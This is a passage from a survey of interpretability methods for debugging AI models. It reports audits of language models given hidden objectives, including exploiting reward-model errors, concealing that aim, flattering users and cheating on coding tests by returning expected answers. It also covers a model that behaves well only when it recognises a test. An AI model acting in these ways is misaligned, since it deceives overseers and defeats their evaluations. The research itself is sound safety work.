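With CBDebug, the two sources of marks led to similar results, given how much the figures varied. For faults like these, software can apparently replace the person who does the marking. The marking requires only common knowledge, such as that a beach is not part of a bird. The instructions to GPT-3.5 defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object.

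Skin lesions are a harder case, because an unusual colour or texture may be a symptom or an irrelevant mark. Enouen and Galhotra tried only automatic marking on them. They measured how often the model scored a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The repair raised this from 39% to 58%, a large improvement, but the model was still far from usable. No dermatologist marked the same concepts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from poor marking and how much from the model.

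## Case studies of experts using extracted concepts

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers planted a defect in a language model, and four teams tried to find it without knowing what it was. The students who removed concepts from image classifiers already knew that the models relied on shortcuts. The four teams' task was closer to that of experts at an AI company, who may know only that a model sometimes behaves oddly.

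### A chatbot trained to please its grader

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. The reward model learns to imitate human judgements, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them.

The researchers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on generated documents that presented all 52 errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. The 52 behaviours were connected only by the claim that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores. At first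 the model freely admitted this aim, so they also trained it not to admit it.

All four teams received the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other things the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list those errors. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

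The teams used several methods besides extracted concepts. They chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its answers with text that looked like private notes, and the model sometimes continued the notes with a reminder not to mention reward models. The decisive step was finding the very small part of the training data that described the errors. Then a team could read the full list of errors in that data or ask the model for it.

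### Searching by feature and searching by text

One researcher on the fastest team found these documents in 90 minutes using SAE features. The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One of them also activated strongly on training documents about reward-model errors.

This looked like a way to read information that the model was withholding, but Anthropic's researchers later thought of a simpler explanation. The prompt and the documents both concern AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so a feature for that subject would respond to both, whatever the model's aims were. They checked this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. Given the same sentence, semantic search found the documents equally well without using the model's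 activations.

Features worked better than semantic search when the expert started from a symptom. Suppose an expert wants to know where the chocolate in an omelette recipe came from. Semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes, because the documents about reward models have little in common with an omelette. But features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking while the model was writing the recipe.

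| Starting point | Semantic search finds | SAE features point to |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about concerning AI behaviour | Documents on reward-model errors | Documents on reward-model errors |
| A recipe with unwanted chocolate | Other recipes | Cooking, and reward-model errors |

An active feature may have no influence on the answer, so the researchers switched the reward-model features on and off. They found that these features contributed to the chocolate in the recipe. A document search cannot establish this, because a document may be in the training data without causing the behaviour. Without features, the direct test would be to remove the documents and train the model again.

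The researchers who made this comparison already knew that reward models were the answer. Someone who did not know would have had to look through a list of active features, mostly about food, and decide to pursue the one about errors in AI training. This is probably easier than noticing a repeated background in five photographs, because that feature is out of place in a recipe.

### How much four teams can show

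The exercise is good evidence that an expert can use an extracted concept to find the cause of an unfamiliar fault, but weak evidence about how much the concepts helped. The successful teams used a mixture of methods, and nobody measured how long the fastest researcher would have taken with semantic search. The 90 minutes also excludes the work of training the SAE.

Even the importance of training data is uncertain. If one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without the data. Anthropic's researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. They also point out that a small set of documents explained everything wrong with this model, which one cannot expect of a real fault.

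Marks, who worked on both the audit and SHIFT, later concluded from the search result that it is easier than he had realised for people to understand training data without looking inside the model, so fewer tasks require interpretability. AI agents have since attempted the same audit.

### OpenAI traces two kinds of misbehaviour

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad material, such as wrong health advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To study it in GPT-4o, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and found a feature for what it calls a "misaligned persona". The written reasoning of reasoning models was also informative, but many models do not produce any, and OpenAI warns that it may not stay useful.

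The researchers found such features by comparing the model before and after the bad training and looking for those whose activity had increased most. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at the features whose activity decreased most. Several of these were related to helpful assistants, and tests linked them causally to good behaviour. An expert who examined only the increases would have missed what the training weakened.

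Debugging by comparing two models requires a closely related model without the fault, and the features that changed most may not cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) found candidate features using only the faulty model. They gave it prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to acceptable ones, and collected one of each for the same prompt. They then estimated how much more each feature had contributed to the bad answer than to the acceptable one.

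Let *L* be the model's prediction error on an answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. At one token of the prompt, the feature's attribution is

δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the slope of *L* with respect to the activation. As in SHIFT, the formula multiplies the feature's activity, here measured relative to its average, by the slope. The result estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to that average. The researchers average this estimate over the prompt and subtract the same figure for the acceptable answer.

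An example with invented numbers shows why this ranking can differ from a ranking by activity. Suppose one feature is 2 units above its average, with a slope of −0.5 for the bad answer and −0.1 for the acceptable one. Its attributions are 1.0 and 0.2, a difference of 0.8. A second feature is 6 units above its average, with a slope of −0.02 for both answers. Its attributions are both 0.12, so the difference is zero. The second feature is three times as far above its average, but it doesn't favour the bad answer over the acceptable one.

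The SAE had about two million features, so switching off each one separately would have taken too much computing. Attribution takes much less because one calculation of the slopes covers every feature, but it assumes that the slope stays roughly constant as the feature changes, which may be false. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore tested the 100 highest-ranked features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text. They suppressed each feature in the faulty model and amplified it in a separate, well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the answers.

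The researchers did this for faults in two models. The first model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and they collected 35 pairs of answers from it. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs for it. In both cases, more of the features could steer the behaviour when they were chosen by attribution than when they were chosen by comparing activity in two models. The features chosen by attribution also had a larger average effect.

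Unexpectedly, of all the candidate features, the same one produced the largest increase in both faults when amplified in a well-behaved model, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the passages that activated this feature most as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, but it described the text the model wrote with the feature amplified as provocative and incendiary. An expert who had only the first description might have dismissed the feature as a harmless one for politics. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature, after its effect.

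Here, the tool identified internal causes that the researchers had not named in advance, including a shared one that they would have had little reason to look for. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, which prompts produced it and how to grade it. They compared two ways of choosing SAE features, so the results do not show whether features were better than simpler methods. They did not report a lasting repair or how long the work took. Incendiary text can count as misaligned whatever the subject, so the feature may be more a general means of producing bad answers than the specific reason the health advice spread.

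### A safety test that stopped working

One of the clearest reports of interpretability helping with a commercial model involves a concept that people supplied. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), when Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

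Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction in the activations that represented being tested. The simplest way to find one is to take two prompts that differ mainly in whether they seem to be a test and subtract one activation from the other:

*h* = *a*(test-like prompt) − *a*(ordinary prompt).

Subtracting *h* at runtime made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour was then roughly 8%. This may not be the model's true rate, because the intervention was only partly effective.

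According to Google DeepMind, a direction from a single pair of prompts worked best and SAE features did not improve on it. This fits Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs have little advantage once someone can name the concept. The researchers already suspected that the model recognised the tests, and forming that suspicion is the part of debugging that extraction is supposed to help with. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the case as a reason to judge interpretability methods by their performance on specific tasks.

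Subtracting a direction might make a model behave worse by damaging it rather than by stopping it from recognising the test. Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty of such work. One check would be to subtract random directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. Dupre la Tour and Mossing made a similar comparison by plotting their results against the typical effects of randomly chosen features.

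### Goodfire's work with Ai2 and OpenAI

Goodfire, a start-up that develops tools for examining models' internals, has worked with several model developers. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their training data, described a project with Goodfire on preference training, in which a language model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how this training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. According to Ai2, the fixes kept the training's broader improvements.

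Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples is more useful for repair than identifying a concept alone, because someone can remove or correct the examples. Tracing requires access to the training data, which three of the four teams in Anthropic's audit had. Ai2's openness provided that access here, but an outside expert examining a closed model usually lacks it. The result is therefore evidence about a tool combined with complete training records. A fair test of the tool would include another group with the same records but without the tool.

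Goodfire's collaboration with OpenAI is more recent and has produced no published findings. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. This shows that a leading developer wanted help explaining its models' behaviour, but not that Goodfire's tools explained the breaches.

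In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models from within the company. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to analyse the models' internals, mainly for monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

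OpenAI will give the assessors access to intermediate versions of its models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. This should help them find faults, but will make it hard to tell how much a concept tool contributed. The assessors might get a hypothesis from an engineer and confirm it with the tool, or the reverse. The units that Goodfire examines may not be SAE features. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that individual neurons are already readable.

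### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs less priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made them a lower priority in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post reporting their experiments. Nobody has a correct list of a language model's concepts to check SAEs against, so they compared SAEs with a strong baseline on a practical task where good concepts should help.

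The task was to recognise when a user's request was harmful. The researchers collected harmful and harmless prompts and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also made harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as requests to count the words in it. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The researchers used another 3,850, from other sources and with other disguises, to test whether a classifier would work on unfamiliar prompts.

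The baseline was a linear classifier trained on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the same kind of classifier that TCAV uses to find a direction for a supplied concept. The alternative classifier could use only one or a few SAE features. The researchers expected the baseline to do better on familiar prompts because it could use everything in the activations. They expected the SAE classifier to do better on unfamiliar prompts because having only a few clear concepts would give it less opportunity to pick up accidental details.

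They measured how often a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the original activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear, on the SAE's copy of the activations | 0.002 worse | 0.048 worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the baseline |
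| One SAE feature | Much worse than the baseline | Worse than the baseline |

The two linear classifiers in the second row differed only in their input, which shows that the SAE's copy had lost information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but did matter for new ones. Smith and colleagues also trained the SAE further on conversations, since its original training text contained none of the model's own replies. This closed only about half of the gap between SAE-based classifiers and the baseline.

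The features helped Smith and colleagues debug their data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They looked at the data and saw that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. They doubt that they would have noticed this with linear classifiers alone, unless they had read through the data.

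They corrected this flaw before the final comparison, which also helped the baseline. Without the correction, the linear classifier might have relied on the question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, Smith and colleagues also cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found similar flaws by reading the texts to which a linear classifier gave the highest scores, a method that requires no SAE.

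This experiment was only part of the reason for the decision. Other groups had obtained poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and most successes with clear baselines involved simple or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably invested too much in them. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring mysterious failures, the use that matters most for debugging.

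### The replies to Google DeepMind

Marks objected that even a perfect set of concepts might not make a classifier with few features work better on new prompts, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that using few features helps than against SAEs. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. Google DeepMind's experiment had no such step, apart from data cleaning.

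One of the researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task, and that if linear classifiers can do it and SAEs cannot, this counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but thought a gap this large implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. He agreed that SAEs had worked best for discovery and suggesting hypotheses.

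They disagreed more about where the value of interpretability lies. Marks attributed only about 35% of it to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of it lay in correcting a model when people know what is wrong but cannot collect data that separates the unwanted cue from the right one. For example, a chatbot that tells people what they already believe and one that tells them the truth give the same answers wherever people's beliefs are correct. Another commenter doubted that this problem would often arise in practice, because the effort that goes into interpretability could instead go into creating the missing data.

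For debugging, this depends on which step takes the most effort. The question-mark feature only had to get someone to look at the data, but a concept used to remove a known cause has to be accurate, because the repair will leave in place anything the concept misses.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind was making a similar distinction. It described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but advised researchers with a clear target to build a dataset for studying it. It also recommended starting with simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and using more complicated ones only if those failed.

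*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by an OpenAI researcher in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. It compares today's methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. As evidence of progress, the essay cites explanations of simple behaviours that a person can fully understand with a day's work.

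Those explanations come from small networks that the researchers trained to be readable. As with FaCT, this is little help to an expert debugging an existing model, although the essay's author expects the techniques to extend to such models. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a plan aimed at debugging would look quite different. Even if complete understanding is possible, reaching it would be too much work just to find a simple fault, such as too many question marks in a dataset.

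### Dermatologists examine skin-cancer classifiers

The language-model cases mostly required knowledge of AI, which the experts had. Debugging medical classifiers also requires medical knowledge, and people who can read activations usually cannot judge a skin lesion. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave and colleagues (2023) worked with dermatologists to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from lesions that resemble it.

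The method produced altered images instead of a list of concepts. A generative model changed each photograph until the classifier gave a different answer, much as in the counterfactuals of the invented animals Peeky and Stretchy. Dermatologists compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists use too, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis.

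Anyone can see that one version of a lesion is darker or pinker than another, but it takes a dermatologist to judge whether the change is a sign of disease, a normal variation or an effect of the lighting. Enouen and Galhotra used software to mark skin-lesion concepts, so this judgement was missing. Without a dermatologist, an engineer might remove a legitimate cue because it looked odd, or keep a bad one because it was inside the lesion.

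Subject knowledge alone cannot show whether the classifier uses a cue. A generative model may change several things at once, including some that do not affect the classifier's output. A dermatologist could wrongly attribute the output to an irrelevant change in skin texture, as some people did with the background in the Peeky and Stretchy experiment. Dermatologists can interpret the differences, but engineers still need to test them by changing each suspected cue separately and measuring the effect.

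### What case reports leave out

A single good case report can show that a tool can lead experts to a real cause, especially if they did not know the cause in advance and then tested it by intervening on the model. But the number of good examples is weak evidence of how often the tool works, because researchers choose which cases to publish.

Teams have an incentive to publish successes more often than failures, which can make a concept tool look more effective than it is. Suppose teams try a tool on 50 faults and it leads them to the cause in ten. If they publish eight of the ten successes and two of the 40 failures, readers will see a success rate of 80% when the real rate is 20%. Smith and colleagues introduced their negative results as material they had not considered suitable for a paper. If they had not written an informal post, one of the most useful comparisons between SAEs and a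 simple baseline might have stayed inside the company.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be selective. Goodfire develops the tools whose successes it reports, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Confidentiality can limit reports even when everyone wants to be candid. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI cannot request this simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but could not check the conclusion.

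Most reports also leave out the expert time needed for preparation. If preparing an SAE took 400 hours of expert time and saved five hours on each fault, a team would have to investigate 80 faults to recover the time spent. A large developer that examines the same model repeatedly might reach that number, but a hospital with one classifier would not. Using an SAE that someone else has already trained avoids most of this preparation, provided it was trained on the right model and suitable data.

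Case reports would be much more informative, though still not experiments, if experts kept better records. They could report the hypotheses they had before opening a concept tool, which simpler methods they had tried, how many features they read, which false leads they followed and how long each took.

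## Studies in which AI agents take the expert's place

An expert can attempt an audit like Anthropic's only once, because knowing the answer would invalidate a second attempt. An investigator agent, a language model that examines another model on its own using tools researchers give it, can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Researchers can therefore repeat an investigation many times, with and without a concept tool. These experiments provide the comparison groups and failure counts that case reports lack, although a tool that helps an agent may not help a person.

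### An agent repeats the human teams' audit

In July 2025, Anthropic reported that it had given an investigator agent the same audit it had earlier set for four human teams. The task was to discover a chatbot's hidden aim, which was to please reward models. The agent could talk to the chatbot, search its training data and read its internal features. Working alone, it succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to anchor on an early hypothesis, as a human expert might. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, presumably because the agents did not all fix on the same idea.

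Three of the four human teams had succeeded, but four teams are too few for a reliable comparison with 42%. Anthropic had used the same audit while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one. The agent sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not. The announcement does not name the model behind the agent, which dates from the time of Claude 4.

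Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. It is unclear from this how much the features contributed, because semantic search had found the decisive documents as well as the features did in the human audit. An agent with semantic search might have done almost as well without the features.

In one published run, features from interpretability tools led the agent to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model. Suggesting hypotheses is the role that Peng and colleagues see for extracted concepts.

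Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a later repeat of the audit that used a different method of reading activations. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a network that learns to describe an activation in plain prose, so the investigator reads text instead of a list of labelled features. Agents with an NLA were better at finding the root cause than agents without one. They could also succeed without seeing the training data, which would be an advantage for an outside expert.

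### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Because a single faulty model may happen to suit one tool, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods, the stronger of which also penalised confessions directly.

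The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always converse with the target and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten predictions of the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if a language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on every target model, for a total of 896 runs per set.

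Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the target's answer. User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, outside any conversation. In some versions the agent had to write the prompts itself, and in others a second language model wrote a varied batch of them.

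| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
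| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 37% for conversation alone in their March 2026 announcement, which does not change the comparison. The best tools did not need access to activations.

SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool collected the features that were active while the target read 50 general prompts, and a language model removed the places where the features had no common theme. Five of the 13 tool sets used the target's internals. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they scored 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than conversation alone. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any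 kind added more than 2.1 points.

The tools that read or changed activations stopped helping when the concealment improved, which is discouraging for the hope that features will reveal concealed behaviours. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind alters a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse.

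The measure of success is also generous. If each successful list contains one right answer, a 58% success rate means about 6% of the predictions are right. Someone still has to find the right answer in each list, although checking a behaviour by talking to the model is usually much quicker than the hour-long test in the earlier cost model.

### A case in which features helped

One planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Among models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear.

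Here, extraction worked as its supporters expect. It led the agent to a subject that the agent would hardly ever have raised otherwise, and the agent then tested the idea without relying on the features. But other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either prefilling or text completion when a second model wrote the prompts, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

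Another behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the target's internals helped the agent find this. The agent did find it through user sampling, in which the target writes a user's message. With varied prompts, this worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the target had learned the behaviour. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies.

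### Why good evidence does not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents often fail to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have produced anyway. A second model that writes varied prompts helps so much because the agent no longer has to think of them.

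A tool can also draw an agent away from a better line of inquiry, just as poor concepts can mislead an expert. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Steering a model towards honesty produced confessions to faults it did not have, which the agents then investigated. On models that agents could otherwise audit fairly easily, this steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points.

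Finally, the agent may see the right evidence but not understand it. One planted model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model cheated on tests. Agents also misread evidence from conversations. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

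People may do some of this better than agents. An experienced programmer might think of cheating on tests as soon as they saw features related to test formats. But a human reader would not necessarily close the gap, since people in Müller and Klausing's experiment made a similar mistake when they failed to see a repeated background as a problem. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had only modest ability as an investigating agent even at the time.

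Better extraction could reduce the amount of irrelevant material. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one set of features on several models at once. For a new model with activation *a*, they first rebuild as much as possible from the shared features, then train a second SAE on the remainder,

*r* = *a* − *Dz*,

where *z* holds the strengths of the shared features and *D* their directions in the new model. Anything the new model has in common with the others mostly drops out, so an unusual aim should be easier to notice. Wu and Che planted aims such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. In all six of the runs in which they ranked the features of the remainder, the planted aim came first. An ordinary SAE and a method that compares two models both failed to do this on the one model where the researchers tried them.

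No agent or person had to use these rankings, so the gap that Sheshadri and colleagues describe could reappear. The method also depends on other models lacking the fault. A bias that every model learned from similar training data would be among the shared features.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that arose naturally. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The function adds the second input to a random number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers' software renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 answers, so the original names had misled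 the model.

An automated system called CHIVE produced this explanation. It collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags surprising behaviour. Then, as an investigator agent, it changes the prompt in one way at a time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs, usually in 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour. Another call to the model judges whether the experiments support the explanation.

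Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to test interpretability tools. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular change to a prompt would alter how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought them worth testing. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

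Some versions of this agent could also make up to five requests to a tool that read the target's activations. The tool was an SAE with labelled features, an NLA or an activation oracle. None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model. On Gemma, with 1,294 claims, the researchers measured how often the agent scored a random true claim higher than a random false one. Across different limits on the number of requests and the amount of output, the tools changed this figure by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

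The overall result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not help either. An agent too weak to use the tools is therefore a less likely explanation for this result than for the results from AuditBench.

### Why the tools did not improve the predictions

The agent read the tools' output, which sometimes helped. In the randomNum example, the NLA described the model as probably generating a number between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases the output omitted important information or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

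Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools' output lacked the causal link between the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. The output usually mentioned both, but the agent could already see both in the conversation. A language model that checked the NLA's descriptions found an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits had changed the behaviour. The agent had to infer causes from what appeared close together. An expert faces the same problem when an SAE shows "snow" and "wolf" active in the same photograph.

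This may also explain why the same kinds of tools had done better in audits with planted faults. A planted aim often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as reward models in a recipe, and the investigator only has to notice it. In natural behaviour, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a function name, which one would expect to find in the activations of a model reading a function.

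The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because changing a feature and watching the behaviour would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. People debugging a real model can intervene, and SHIFT and OpenAI's work on misaligned answers both used interventions to find out which features mattered. The CHIVE result therefore applies only to reading features.

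Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Karvonen and colleagues note on Anthropic's blog that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. Anthropic also uses the tools to investigate what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was hiding something, which is hard to settle by changing the prompt. The researchers still think that failure on simple, checkable behaviour is a bad sign for harder cases. They advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

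A common reply is that interpretability tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this reply on four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for their five best guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator who already knows the behaviour may therefore not need a tool to think of its cause.

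The test had only four cases, and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have contained hints. Somebody had also noticed the behaviour before the test began, so the result is not evidence against using features to find problems that nobody has seen, such as the question marks in Google DeepMind's dataset. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning for unknown problems is a real use.

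CHIVE is a strong example of automated investigation without extracted concepts. It found behaviours, proposed causes and tested them for about $1.90 each in model fees, excluding the cost of running the target. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of its written explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, so they graded the tools only against measured results. CHIVE explains which part of a prompt triggers a behaviour, but not what in the training data produced it, and it does not fix the behaviour.

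The researchers spent more manual effort on deciding what counted as surprising than on any other step, because written criteria alone produced dull and repetitive findings. They reviewed flagged prompts over many rounds and built up a pool of 185 examples for the model to imitate. They still supplied human judgement, but did so once, in advance, as Barez and colleagues recommend.

### When published expert answers are the standard

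Natural faults have no answer key, so one way to grade an agent is to check whether it agrees with experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this with circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that together carry out one task. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of its parts are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

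The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a list of the components in each of six circuits that experts had analysed in published papers. The agent had to find out what each component did. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. For example, it could replace a component's output with the output from a different sentence and see how the model's answer changed. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5 judged which of the experts' descriptions each of the agent's descriptions matched.

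The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it rarely agreed with them completely. A much simpler system, in which the same model received one fixed batch of results and answered immediately, also looked competitive. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or comparing final answers could not detect what they added.

Some disagreements came from the experts' mistakes or omissions. One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 other texts, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader who relied on the paper would have marked the agent down, even though its doubt was reasonable.

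An agent may also agree with the experts because it remembers their published findings. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for "Mary" without giving it any data, it listed the individual heads and their roles from memory. Its reports from the investigation had given little sign of this, because it had not mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the paper's terminology. For another circuit, it could guess roughly what the experts had found.

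To see how far the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results by mixing them with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × (real result) + α × (shuffled result).

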